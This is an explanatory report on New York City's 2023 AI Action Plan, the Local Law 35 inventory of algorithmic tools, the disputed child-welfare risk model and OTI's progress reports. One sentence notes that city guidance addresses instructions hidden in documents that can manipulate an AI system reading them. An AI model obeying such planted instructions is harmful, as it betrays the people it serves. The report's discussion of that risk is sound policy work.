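# New York City's 2023 AI Action Plan and the governance of AI in city government

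## What did the Action Plan promise, and why was it written?

On October 16, 2023, New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI), the agency that manages technology for the city government, published *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The Action Plan lists 37 actions, grouped into seven initiatives, that OTI promised to start or finish over roughly two years. Their purpose was to help city agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) while guarding against bias, inaccuracy, loss of privacy and weak security. Mayor Eric Adams and Matthew Fraser, the city's chief technology officer and the head of OTI, presented it as the first plan of its kind from a major US city.

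City agencies had relied on algorithms for years by then. The NYC Mayor's Office's launch announcement, *Mayor Adams Releases First-of-Its-Kind Plan For Responsible Artificial Intelligence Use* (2023), gives two modest examples: software that plans routes for business inspectors, and a machine learning model that looks for anomalies in the city's utility bills. Other tools affect people more directly. The Administration for Children's Services, the child welfare agency, uses one to judge which children may be at higher risk of violence. The tool's inputs include neighborhood and family size, which correlate with socioeconomic status, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*.

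OTI cited the arrival of generative AI, systems that produce text or images on request, as one reason for acting in 2023. Other reasons were that more agencies expected to adopt AI and that state auditors had criticized the city's governance of it in February 2023. The city had also tried more than once before to set rules.

### The attempts before the Action Plan

The first attempt began as a much stronger bill. In August 2017, Council Member James Vacca proposed that agencies publish the source code of any algorithm they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city, and that they let the public test it. City officials objected that disclosure would create security risks and allow people to game the systems. According to *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019), a history compiled with a coalition of civil rights advocates and researchers, negotiations had removed every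 disclosure requirement by December and left only a task force to study "automated decision systems." The Council passed that version 47 to 0.

The task force began meeting in May 2018 and spent much of its time on how to define an automated decision system. At a Council hearing in April 2019, its chairs revealed that the city did not plan to give members a list of the systems agencies were using. Members eventually reviewed four examples. In its report, the New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) acknowledged that the legal definition arguably covered internet searches and spreadsheets. Its main recommendation was to create a central body to guide agencies. The recommendations were advisory, and they did not include enforcement powers for that body because members disagreed about whether it should have them.

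Mayor Bill de Blasio released the report on November 19, 2019, and on the same day signed *Executive Order No. 50* (2019), which created the position of algorithms management and policy officer. The officer was to write governing principles, design a framework for assessing agencies' tools, collect agency reports on them, and set up a procedure for investigating complaints from people a tool might have harmed. A steering committee of senior officials and a seven-member committee would advise the officer. The seven-member committee had to hold at least one public meeting a year, and the Speaker of the City Council would appoint three of its members. A week later Council Member Peter Koo introduced the bill that became Local Law 35 of 2022, which makes agencies report each year on the algorithmic tools they use.

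In October 2021, near the end of de Blasio's term, a different office, the NYC Mayor's Office of the Chief Technology Officer, published *The New York City Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2021). This broader document covered private companies, education and the workforce as well as city agencies. It also included the algorithms officer's first results, which listed 16 tools at nine of the nearly 100 agencies and offices covered by the executive order. The office called its strategy a first step, described its proposals as "opportunities," and reserved the city's right to cancel it at any time.

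Adams took office in January 2022 and reorganized all of this within weeks. *Executive Order 3* (2022) turned the Department of Information Technology and Telecommunications into OTI and placed the offices for cybersecurity, data analytics and information privacy inside it. The order also abolished the position of algorithms officer, revoked de Blasio's order, and gave OTI a general duty to guide agencies in the responsible use and assessment of algorithms. The revocation ended the complaints procedure and the committee with Council appointees, and Adams's order replaced them with nothing specific. The Action Plan appeared 21 months later. OTI's account of the background in the plan starts in 2020 and leaves out the task force.

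### Definition, scope and consultation

OTI defined AI broadly, as "an umbrella term without precise boundaries" for techniques that use data to make predictions, recommendations, rankings or other decisions. Its examples range from deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, to statistical regression, which fits a line or curve to data and can be done in an ordinary spreadsheet program. The wording adapts a definition in the 2021 strategy. OTI deliberately kept it broad to avoid missing opportunities or risks. It left more precise work to action 1.2, which was to define key terms, and action 1.4, which was to produce a typology, a sorted list of the kinds of AI project the city runs.

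A definition this broad causes little trouble while no duties depend on it, but it becomes a problem once somebody has to decide which tools need a review. The task force had already faced this problem. Its members could not agree on a narrower definition, so they proposed that agencies rank their tools by priority, using criteria such as the size and permanence of a tool's possible effects on people. The Action Plan has no equivalent ranking. Action 6.4 mentions tailoring contract terms to a project's risk profile, but no action calls for stricter treatment of tools used in areas such as policing or child welfare.

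OTI also cautioned that "AI" does not mean the same thing as "algorithmic tool," the term in Local Law 35. For example, the algorithm that matches students to public high schools has obvious consequences, but the 2021 strategy explicitly does not count it as AI.

The plan applies only to AI that the city government uses. OTI left private companies' use of AI to other agencies, such as the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces a 2021 law on bias audits of hiring software. The plan also leaves out the quality of the city's data. OTI called that data a key foundation for AI but was handling its quality in a separate program.

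To write the plan, OTI consulted more than 50 staff from 18 agencies and offices, including the police, the child welfare agency and the Department of Education. It also drew on interviews for the 2021 strategy and spoke to experts from ten outside organizations, most of them universities or research institutes. The others included two technology industry groups, Tech:NYC and the NY Tech Alliance, and a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). People at at least five of the ten gave statements of support for the launch. Several groups that had pressed the task force hardest are not on the list, including the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, the Brennan Center for Justice and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project. OTI therefore heard more from technical and academic experts than from organizations that represent the people the tools are used on.

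### The seven initiatives

Initiative 1, on governance, is the core of the plan. In its early actions, OTI promised to form a Steering Committee of representatives from OTI and other agencies (1.1), establish guiding principles (1.2), and issue quick guidance on generative AI (1.3). OTI also promised to expand public reporting beyond the existing practice under Local Law 35 (1.5) and to publish a first set of AI policies (1.7).

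Two further actions in this initiative matter most to the public. Under action 1.6, OTI would begin developing a risk assessment to check existing and proposed AI projects for problems such as unreliability, bias, weak security or threats to privacy. Under action 1.8, it would keep reviewing tools after agencies had put them to use, checking whether each one still did its stated job and whether it had drifted, or lost accuracy because conditions had changed while the model stayed the same. Reviewers would follow the same process for both, so any delay to 1.6 would also delay 1.8.

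The plan's principles, assessment framework, agency reporting and committee of officials had all appeared in de Blasio's 2019 order. The order also included a complaints procedure, which none of the plan's 37 actions revives.

Initiative 2 concerns relationships outside city government. Its main action is the Advisory Network (2.2), a group from universities, industry, civil society, community organizations and organized labor that OTI would consult on AI policy. OTI would choose the members, and it would choose the topics with the Steering Committee. Unlike the 2019 committee, the Network has no fixed size, Council appointees or duty to meet in public. This made it easier to assemble and adjust but left it without any standing independent of OTI.

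The next three initiatives mostly aim to build capacity. Under Initiative 3, OTI planned listening sessions and a website for the public, and guidance to agencies on involving residents in AI projects. Under Initiative 4, it planned a survey of the skills agencies lacked, new training for city staff, and possibly a civil service title for data scientists. Under Initiative 5, it planned to help agencies with projects under way by working out when to build a tool in-house and when to buy one, defining who does what, and offering technical support and risk analysis.

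Initiative 6 deals with purchasing, where the city has leverage over vendors. An agency that buys an AI tool may not be able to see how it works, and after signing it can insist only on what the contract provides. Action 6.2 was to create a directory of the AI tools the city had already bought, with guidance on their appropriate use. Agencies would share the directory among themselves, but OTI did not promise to publish it. Action 6.4 was to produce procurement standards covering matters such as performance, explainability, fairness and privacy. The 2021 strategy had suggested something similar, an "AI rider" that agencies could attach to contracts. OTI's wording, "contract standards, terms, or guidance," left open whether the standards would be binding. Vendors could refuse to meet them unless they were written into the contract.

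Initiative 7 has only two actions. OTI would keep the plan up to date (7.1) and publish an annual progress report (7.2).

### The deadlines

OTI promised to complete 17 of the actions by a stated date. It promised only to start another 17 by a stated date and then continue them indefinitely. It marked the remaining three "ongoing" and gave no date. The counts in the table are based on the plan's text.

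| Initiative | Actions | Complete by a date | Initiate by a date | Ongoing | Start within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Governance framework | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| 2. External relationships | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 3. Public engagement | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 4. Knowledge and skills | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 5. Implementation support | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 6. Acquisition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
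| 7. Updates and reporting | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 37 | 17 | 17 | 3 | 29 |

Of the 29 actions due to start within a year, OTI committed to finishing 16 in that time and beginning the other 13. The NYC Mayor's Office described this accurately in its announcement as 29 actions "started or completed." But Fraser told reporters at the launch event that 27 of the actions "will be completed within the next year," according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Transcript* (2023). That is 11 more than OTI had committed to in writing.

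OTI set firm deadlines mostly for the easier work. It gave itself three months to set up the Steering Committee, write the principles, issue the generative AI guidance and draw up an agenda for outside engagement. Seven more tasks were due for completion at 12 months, including the website, the skills survey and the directory of procured tools. But OTI only had to begin developing the risk assessment by October 2024 and begin monitoring tools in use by October 2025. It set no date for having a working process in either case, so a few preliminary meetings could arguably have satisfied the wording. The procurement standards are the main exception, since they were substantial work and had to be completed by October 2025, the latest completion date in the plan.

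The softer wording is defensible because a review process is never really finished. The technology and the tools under review keep changing, and OTI said it would update its process continually. Still, OTI could have set a date for a first working version and revised it afterwards.

### Legal force and money

The Action Plan sets out what the executive branch intended to do. The City Council did not enact it, and Adams did not issue it as an executive order. Nearly all of its 37 actions are tasks for OTI itself, and five have titles that begin with "Explore." The plan does not require agencies to submit tools for risk assessment, wait for approval before using them, or withdraw them if they perform badly, and it contains no penalties.

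Executive Order 3, which is separate from the plan, comes closest to binding agencies. In it, Adams directed all agencies to cooperate with OTI as the chief technology officer put technology, security and privacy policies into effect. OTI could have relied on that instruction for any AI policy it wrote under the Action Plan. But the order specifies no consequence for an agency that ignores it, and a later mayor could revoke it as easily as Adams had revoked de Blasio's.

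The city had some reason to start with guidance. In 2019 the task force had recommended a phased approach, warning against burdening agencies with untested requirements. That argument was weaker by 2023, because NIST and the federal Government Accountability Office had published frameworks for managing AI, and OTI named both as possible models for its own policies. In November 2025, when the Council passed bills to give the city's AI rules a stronger legal basis, Route Fifty reported that Council Member Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the Council's technology committee, had dismissed the plan as "Words on a page."

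The plan also included no budget and no commitment to hire a set number of staff. The closest it came was action 5.5, under which OTI would analyze the staff and money it needed to support agencies' projects. The task force had recommended sufficient funding and staff for both the central body and each agency that had to manage these systems. For accountability, OTI relied on an annual progress report that it would write itself.

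## What does the city disclose about the algorithms it uses?

The city's main public record of its algorithms is an annual inventory required by the New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022). Each agency must report every algorithmic tool it used at least once during the year. Agencies submit their entries by December 31. OTI compiles them into a report, which it must send to the mayor and the Council speaker by March 31. It also posts the report online. Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026) describes New York as one of only a few cities that publish such a list.

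For each tool, an agency must give six things:

- its name and a brief description
- its purpose
- the type and source of the data
- how the agency uses the results
- any vendor's involvement, with the vendor's name "when feasible"
- the date the agency began using it, if known

Agencies must withhold details that would break another law, endanger the public or interfere with an active investigation.

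The law sets no penalty for an agency that reports late, omits a tool or reports nothing. It also gives OTI no power to inspect agencies' systems, so the inventory depends on agencies recognizing and declaring their own tools, and state auditors have found it incomplete.

### Which tools count

In the latest edition, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), OTI turns the legal definition into three tests. To be listed, a tool must meet all three. It must use machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis. It must make decisions or help staff make them. And those decisions must materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests, including access to city services.

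OTI illustrates the tests with examples. An online form that checks applicants against eligibility rules in state law fails the first test because it applies fixed criteria and analyzes no data. A statistical study of which clients tend to have bad outcomes fails the second test if managers only read it. But if an agency turns a similar study into an index and uses it to decide which new clients get priority, the index counts. A model that predicts which of an agency's vehicles will break down fails the third test, even though it is predictive analytics and the agency uses it every month to schedule maintenance. The model used to find anomalies in the city's utility bills would probably fail the third test too, and it does not appear in the latest inventory.

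The law therefore leaves out some AI and covers some tools that are not AI, such as the high school matching algorithm. Alex Foard of OTI made the same distinction in testimony to the Council, transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*.

Agencies do not always apply the tests consistently. The public school system reports a calculation that averages teachers' observation scores using weights set in collective bargaining, even though this looks much like the fixed criteria that OTI says do not count. This kind of over-reporting does little harm, but an agency that reads the tests too narrowly can leave out something important without anyone outside the agency knowing.

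### Why the number has risen

| Year of use | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

The number of agencies taking part has also grown, from 45 for 2023 to 56 for 2024 and 58 for 2025. For 2025, 39 of the 58 reported that they had no algorithmic tools, including the Department of Buildings, the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority. In 2024 OTI invited 24 more offices to participate, including the City Council, which wrote the law. The Council does not appear in the report for 2024 or 2025.

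The list grew by a net 31 tools in 2025, to 86, its largest increase so far. New use explains most of the increase if the agencies' dates are right, since agencies first used 28 of the tools that year. Of the other 58, at least eight were in use earlier but missing from the previous year's report. The Department of Youth and Community Development, for example, had run a public chatbot since September 2020 but reported no tools for 2024. At least five tools dropped off the list.

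Half of the 28 new tools are in OTI's "data transformation" category, mostly software that captions, transcribes, translates, drafts text or makes images. Many of them probably count only because OTI told agencies in the previous edition, *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2025), that any tool that creates, transforms or edits information for the public has a material public impact. OTI called this a clarification, but it added a great deal of ordinary office software to the reports and makes the figures for 2022 and 2023 hard to compare with later ones. The other 14 new tools include some with higher stakes, such as a Department of Correction model that labels people entering jail as at high or low risk of reoffending so that staff can offer extra services to the high-risk group.

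The totals are also a poor guide to how much algorithms affect residents. The health department has the most entries, 17, but 13 of them are laboratory programs for analyzing genetic sequences, each listed separately. Four mayoral offices that use ChatGPT share a single entry.

The disclosures also contain two apparent inconsistencies. The Department of Housing Preservation and Development reported no tools, but the Department of Social Services reported using a model that the housing department built to identify buildings where landlords may be harassing tenants. The housing department may not use the model itself, but the report gives no reason for the omission. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI*, a survey of the 2025 list, includes a tool that assesses residents' videos of idling vehicles, which is in OTI's report for 2024 but missing from the March 2026 document. The online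 data set, which the city updated in April, may differ from that document.

### One entry in full

The Administration for Children's Services (ACS), the city's child welfare agency, uses the Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol to select open investigations for review by its quality assurance unit. ACS conducts about 50,000 investigations a year, and the unit has the staff to review about 3,000 of them while they are open. Ten days into an investigation, a machine learning model estimates how likely each child in the case is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. The tool ranks open investigations by the estimate for the child at highest risk in each, and reviewers examine the cases at the top. If they find gaps in documentation or practice, they follow up with the field office until it has addressed them.

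The tool passes the first test because it uses machine learning, and the second because its ranking decides who gets a review. It also appears to pass the third, because a review can affect a family's interests by leading investigators to take further steps with them. This is more debatable, since ACS presents the review as a check on its own staff.

For 2025, ACS disclosed the following:

| Field | ACS's entry |
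|---|---|
| First used | May 2018 |
| Purpose | Selecting investigations for quality assurance review |
| Training data | 815,284 observations from investigations closed in 2012–2022 |
| Test data | 205,241 observations from the same period |
| Input data | ACS records of a family's past and current involvement, including investigations and time in foster care |
| Output | Ranked list of open investigations |
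| Autonomy | "Informative," the lowest of four levels |
| Frequency of use | Daily |
| Vendor | None |
| Changes in 2025 | Retrained on newer cases; extended to a separate track for some child protection cases |

This is more than many agencies provide, and it lets readers see that the model has changed. The version described a year earlier was trained on 142,026 observations from 2014 to 2016. But while the entry gives the number of cases ACS tested the model on, it does not report how the model performed, including its error rates or its results by race or ethnicity. It also omits the model's variables and whether families learn that the tool has selected them.

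The description of the testing raises two questions. ACS tested the earlier version on cases from the year after the training period, which resembles real use, where the model has to predict the future. It tested the new version on cases from the same years as the training cases. For two of its other models, ACS specifies that no family appears in both the training and test sets, which stops a model from scoring well merely by recognizing families it has seen before. It gives no such assurance for this tool.

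The autonomy label, "informative," also fits awkwardly. OTI defines it to mean that an employee can use or disregard the output at will, but ACS does not show the scores to reviewers or investigators, so it is unclear who could disregard them.

### The dispute over the child welfare tool

Some of the missing information is in The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025). The Markup obtained ACS's internal audit of the tool through a public records request. The findings concern the model before the 2025 retraining, and ACS has not disclosed how much of that design it kept.

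That model used 279 variables, including the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of siblings, the caretaker's physical and mental health, and the length of calls made to the agency about a child. A reader would not guess most of these from the description of the input data in the city's entry. Race was not a variable, but the auditors acknowledged that the model used "variables that may act as partial proxies for race," such as geography.

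The audit also described the tool's predictions about flagged cases as "more likely to be incorrect than correct." This is normal when a model looks for something rare. Suppose that 2 percent of all investigations were followed by severe harm, and that the tool could pick out a group with ten times the average risk. Four out of five families in that group would still be false alarms, even though the tool did much better than random selection. Whether that is acceptable depends on how the review affects these families.

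ACS argues that the tool is better than the alternatives. The audit found that the tool predicted past cases of harm more accurately than ACS's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one year old. According to Vice, ACS told state auditors that in its own comparison with experienced caseworkers, the model produced fewer false positives and was more equitable across racial groups. An ACS spokesperson told The Markup that no predictive tool is entirely free from bias, but that ACS checks whether the model performs similarly for different groups and that staff make all decisions about interventions.

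These arguments would be strong if outsiders could check them. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing* quotes the internal audit as finding "substantial variation across race/ethnic groups." ACS attributed the variation partly to real differences and partly to "some implicit and systemic biases." Publishing the comparison with caseworkers and the results for each group would do much to settle the matter, but the inventory does not require either.

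Critics object more fundamentally that the model learns from cases ACS has substantiated, and that ACS scrutinizes some families more than others. Better accuracy figures would not answer this objection. The Markup reports that people call the agency about Black families at seven times the rate for white families. Richard Wexler of the National Coalition for Child Protection Reform argued in Defector that such predictions can be self-fulfilling. If investigators mistake a family's poverty for neglect, and the family is still poor a year later, they may well make the same mistake again, and the model will appear to have been right. The objection is somewhat weaker for this tool than for ACS's models that predict neglect, because this tool predicts only physical and sexual abuse. It still applies to the extent that investigators find more abuse where they look more often.

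The effect of a review on families is unknown. ACS's entry describes follow-up with the field office about "routine, required documentation or practice." An agency spokesperson told The Markup that a senior specialist may also direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, refer the family to services or consult the agency's lawyers. ACS said it had not studied whether the extra review changes the outcome of a case, and that an experiment would not be feasible. It could still learn something by comparing investigations that just made the list with those that just missed it.

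Families cannot raise any of this in their own cases because ACS does not tell them, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the tool flags an investigation. According to Vice, when state auditors asked whether the public could complain about the algorithm, ACS saw no grounds for complaints because its staff make the final decision in every case. Several lawyers and parents told The Markup they had never heard of the tool, though it had been on the city's public list for years.

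Some of the criticism is unfair. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected that it was unclear how many cases ACS had analyzed or whether it had done any auditing. But OTI's March 2025 report gives the number of observations, and The Markup's article is largely about an audit, though that audit became public only because a journalist asked for it.

### Captions and police tools

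The same form also covers trivial uses. The Department of Youth and Community Development lists ChatGPT, which its communications staff use to shorten captions, suggest social media posts and adjust reading levels. The Department of Environmental Protection reported using Google's Gemini once, to help make an icon for a noise app.

No field ranks the entries by their possible effect on people, so readers must judge for themselves which are important. The autonomy field usefully describes how much a person intervenes, but it can mislead readers about importance, because a tool that only advises can do far more damage than one that captions a meeting by itself. Twelve tools have the highest rating, "fully autonomous," and most of them produce captions, transcripts or translations. The child welfare tool and all three police tools have the lowest rating.

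The New York Police Department's three entries are for facial recognition, which it has used since 2011; ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire; and Patternizr, which looks for similar crimes that may belong to one pattern. Patternizr, which the department built itself, has the fullest entry. The department says it trained separate models for burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies, using about 10,000 patterns of each from 2006 to 2015. For the two purchased tools, it describes the training data only as proprietary to the vendor, but it says that trained investigators review possible facial matches and acoustic experts check suspected gunshots.

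None of the three entries gives an error rate, such as how often facial recognition suggests the wrong person or ShotSpotter sends officers to a noise that was not gunfire. The police department also listed the frequency of use for all three as "Not specified," while the youth department reported that its chatbot handles about 2,100 requests a day. The police reported four tools for 2024, and the newer report does not explain why it lists only three.

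The police name their facial recognition vendor, DataWorks. The Fire Department and the Department of Investigation also use facial recognition but list their vendors as "Not disclosable," citing confidentiality agreements. The law's phrase "when feasible" can be read to allow this.

### What the Action Plan changed

OTI has kept its promise to expand public reporting (action 1.5). In the report for 2024, it added six questions and amended four, based on research for the Action Plan. These questions covered topics such as who in the agency owns a tool, what kind of computation it performs and whom it affects. Twelve agencies took part for the first time, but only the Commission on Racial Equity among them had a tool to report, an Adobe program for making social media images.

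In the summer of 2025, OTI held four public sessions at branches of the Queens Public Library, each with 10 to 30 people. Afterwards it asked agencies for more detail on data and vendors, and added questions about autonomy, frequency of use and where to read more to the form, which now has 18 items. OTI also publishes the inventory on NYC Open Data as the *Algorithmic Tools Compliance Report*. Anyone can download and sort the file, which makes comparing agencies much easier than in a document of more than 100 pages.

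The additions describe the tools more fully but do not show whether they work. The form has no field for accuracy, bias testing or complaints. Agencies also do not have to report what they pay for a tool, the terms of the contract or the names of subcontractors, as Foard confirmed at a Council hearing transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on Local Law 35 reporting timeline and requirements* (2024). The GUARD Act, a package of three bills that the Council passed in November 2025, adds a separate public list of systems the city has assessed. But OTI could add a question about test results without a new law, as it did with its questions about autonomy and frequency of use.

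## How much of the plan was carried out?

By October 2025, two years after publishing the Action Plan, OTI counted 27 of the 37 actions as complete, 8 as in progress and 2 as still to come. It had set up its committees, written principles and guidance for staff, and held public sessions. It had not finished the risk assessment, the monitoring of tools in use or the procurement standards, the parts of the plan most likely to change how an agency buys or uses a particular tool.

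### The two progress reports

OTI tracks its own work in the *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2024) and its 2025 edition. The counts below come from the table at the end of each report, which gives the status of every action.

| Initiative | Complete, 2024 | In progress, 2024 | To come, 2024 | Complete, 2025 | In progress, 2025 | To come, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
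| 1. Governance framework | 6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 2. External relationships | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Public engagement | 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. Knowledge and skills | 5 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Implementation support | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Acquisition | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 7. Updates and reporting | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 24 | 8 | 5 | 27 | 8 | 2 |

The 2024 table shows 32 actions complete or in progress, but the text of the same report gives 30. Later that month, Alex Foard of OTI told the City Council that the number was 31, in testimony transcribed in citymeetings.nyc's *Key accomplishments of the AI Action Plan* (2024). Fraser repeated that figure the following March, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Progress on the NYC AI Action Plan* (2025). It is unclear why the figures differ, but the discrepancy matters little in itself because all three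 exceed the 29 actions that OTI had promised to start or finish in the first year.

A bigger problem is that "initiated or completed" combines finished work with work that has barely begun, which makes the two easy to confuse. citymeetings.nyc's *Overview of OTI's completed activities and future plans* (2024), a summary of another exchange at the same hearing, credits OTI with completing 31 actions, when its own table showed 24. At the launch, Fraser had predicted that 27 actions would be completed within a year, but OTI took two years to complete that many.

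Three actions became complete in the second year: exploring partnerships with outside groups (2.4), exploring ways to bring in AI talent for limited periods (4.5), and exploring new contracts (6.5). OTI can complete such an action by looking into an idea and deciding against it. The Action Plan's text for action 6.5 begins with "If indicated." The 2025 report mentions policy research with New York University and The New School, which fits action 2.4, but it mentions no outside team working on a city AI project and no new citywide contract. Five of the plan's actions begin with "Explore." Of the other 32, 22 were complete in both years.

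OTI does not define "complete" in either report. For 13 of the 27 complete actions, such as expanding public reporting (1.5), OTI had promised only to begin work by a certain date. It seems to count these as complete once the work is established. It was stricter about the risk assessment (1.6), which had the same kind of deadline but stayed "in progress" both years. The tables omit completion dates, so they don't show which actions were late.

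OTI had begun all 17 of the actions it originally promised to begin by October 2025, and had completed 13 of the 17 it originally promised to complete by then. Of the three actions without a deadline, it had completed one, tracking AI developments and sharing them with agencies (4.6), and had not started the other two.

OTI does not appear to have published a third report, which was due in October 2026. It had marked the action to publish an annual report (7.2) as complete in both earlier reports.

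### Principles and definitions

OTI issued its AI principles and its first guidance on generative AI in March 2024, about seven weeks after the deadline. It revised both on December 30, 2025, two days before Adams left office.

The current principles document, OTI's *Artificial Intelligence*, sets out five:

- **Validity and reliability:** the system suits its task and keeps working as conditions change.
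- **Social responsibility:** agencies consider fairness, effects on workers, cost and environmental impact.
- **Information privacy:** agencies follow the city's existing privacy law and policies.
- **Cybersecurity:** agencies protect systems against both ordinary attacks and those specific to AI.
- **Trust and transparency:** agencies consider disclosure, public engagement and human alternatives.

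OTI only "encourages" agencies to consider these principles, although it issued them under Executive Order 3, which might have supported firmer language.

The same document gives the city a more precise definition of AI. OTI dropped the Action Plan's "umbrella term" wording and adopted a definition from federal law, which describes AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. The typology promised in action 1.4 explains how to apply this definition. The city first released it publicly on December 31, 2025 (New York City, 2025). An AI system builds a model from data and uses that model to produce its outputs, whereas other software follows a fixed procedure. A program that applies a set formula is therefore not AI, but a regression model that learns its formula from past cases is.

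The typology describes each system by six characteristics: the people and organizations involved, its purpose, the kind of computation, the equipment it runs on, how the agency obtains it, and its autonomy. One worked example is software that rates customer service staff from their supervisors' written reports. The rating alone determines raises, and neither the staff nor the agency can dispute it. OTI classifies the system as "scoring" and "fully autonomous," and records that an outside body developed it. The typology is useful for describing a tool consistently, but none of the six characteristics measures how badly an error could hurt someone.

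The typology also shows how loosely OTI used the word "complete." The typology was due in April 2024, and OTI marked it complete that October, but the document's history dates the initial version to January 2025. Some of the work existed earlier, since OTI had included two of the typology's characteristics in its October 2024 form for reporting algorithmic tools.

### What staff may do with generative AI

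The generative AI guidance probably affects ordinary city employees most directly. The second version, OTI's *NYC Use Guidance*, provides questions and explanations for each of the five principles, and instructions and examples for most of them. OTI wants staff to ask first whether generative AI is the only feasible way to do a job, and whether their agency has enough people to check the results. It warns that checking can take so much work that it cancels the expected gain in productivity.

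Staff should try a system on a small scale before using it widely, and check its output even when it looks right. For citations, they should confirm both that the source exists and that it supports the point. They should also involve workers in decisions about new systems and tell readers when AI has helped produce something. OTI illustrates the advice with examples:

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
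| Good practice | Drafting a summary of public meeting notes, which staff then revise and check |
| Good practice | Testing a city services chatbot with a range of residents before expanding it |
| Poor practice | Drafting talking points for a press conference without review by a subject expert |
| Poor practice | Publishing AI-written answers on a public website without staff review or disclosure |
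| Prohibited | Using a free image generator and a personal account for an unreleased city project |
| Prohibited | Entering sensitive or restricted city data into a free web-based system |
| Required | Reporting a generative AI summarization tool under Local Law 35 |

Both prohibitions concern accounts and data security, where the city already had mandatory policies, including a January 2025 cybersecurity policy on AI that OTI shares only with city personnel. The cybersecurity section is also the only one that sets out what staff "must" do, while the others mostly use "should." Publishing unchecked answers about city services could mislead thousands of residents, but OTI calls it poor practice rather than prohibiting it.

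The revision covers AI agents, which can run code or query databases as well as write text, and the risk that instructions hidden in a document will manipulate a system that reads it. OTI plans further guidance on common uses such as machine translation and notetaking.

### The Steering Committee and the Advisory Network

Leaders from 16 city agencies meet every quarter as the Steering Committee. They review OTI's progress on the plan, discuss developments in AI governance, and share advice about building and buying systems. The Action Plan gave the committee a role in both "input toward and oversight of AI activities," but it has worked mainly as a forum for advice. Neither the committee nor the Advisory Network reviews individual agencies' tools, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Privacy concerns and information sharing in AI governance groups* (2024).

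The Network had a little over a dozen members in October 2024. Government Technology's *NYC Reveals Progress, Guidance on Generative AI* names six:

- Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence
- Marjorie Velázquez, vice president of policy at Tech:NYC
- Elizabeth Watkins, a research scientist at Intel Labs
- Clifford Stein, interim director of Columbia University's Data Science Institute
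- Jeannette Wing, Columbia's executive vice president for research
- Stefaan Verhulst, a founder of The GovLab and The Data Tank

Four of the six came from Columbia, Tech:NYC or The GovLab, which OTI had already consulted while writing the plan. The article lists labor among the sectors represented, but none of the six comes from a union. Foard told the Council that some members were nominated and that OTI approached others it already knew of, according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Creation and function of the AI advisory network* (2024). Membership had no cap, and anyone could suggest a member through OTI's website.

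The whole Network had met once by then, in the summer of 2024, and OTI hoped to convene it again before the end of the year. Otherwise OTI contacted members individually when it wanted their expertise. According to the 2024 progress report, members commented on draft policies and advised on testing AI models. The 2025 report says only that OTI consulted the Network "on ad hoc bases," and doesn't give the number of meetings or the topics discussed.

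OTI does not appear to have published any of the Network's advice, so outsiders cannot tell what members recommended or whether OTI followed it. Some of OTI's documents credit outside help. The revised generative AI guidance, for instance, lists two people from the Aspen Policy Academy among its authors, but does not identify them as Network members.

### Public engagement and training

OTI held several public listening sessions in the first year and set up a website for its AI policies and reports. OTI's *AI Public Participation & Engagement Guidance* (2025), which advises other agencies on involving residents in their own projects (action 3.4), took effect on December 15, 2025, 14 months after its deadline.

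OTI suggests that agencies set priorities according to a tool's possible impact, such as whether it limits someone's rights, determines their benefits or changes their risk of harm. Residents could help decide whether an AI tool is a sensible answer to a problem. Later they could comment on vendor requirements, help test the tool, or flag decisions that need an appeal. The suggested methods include surveys, public meetings, resident panels and "red teaming," in which participants try to make a system fail. OTI also points agencies to a pilot fund that pays residents for their time with cash gift cards.

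This advice is practical, and it comes closer than anything else produced under the plan to giving affected people a say. But OTI leaves the decision to each agency, and the advice does not give residents who believe a tool has treated them unfairly a right to a hearing.

OTI surveyed the skills agencies needed in their staff and turned a group for agency technologists into the AI Collaborative, which is also open to people in other roles. It counted its first training efforts (4.4) as complete in 2024. A year later it had developed new material to teach all city personnel the basics of AI, including kinds other than generative AI, and expected to publish it soon. Neither progress report gives the number of people trained or their opinions of the training, although one of OTI's target outcomes was for staff to find the resources valuable.

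### Risk assessment and monitoring

Most of the work on risk assessment (1.6) fell in the second year. When Council Member Gutiérrez asked about it in October 2024, Foard said it was too early to set out the steps or know what the public would be able to see (citymeetings.nyc, *Responsibility for AI risk assessment and potential public disclosure*, 2024). When she asked whether OTI might recommend that an agency stop using a tool, he again said it was too early to know (citymeetings.nyc, *OTI's capacity to recommend ceasing use of AI tools*, 2024).

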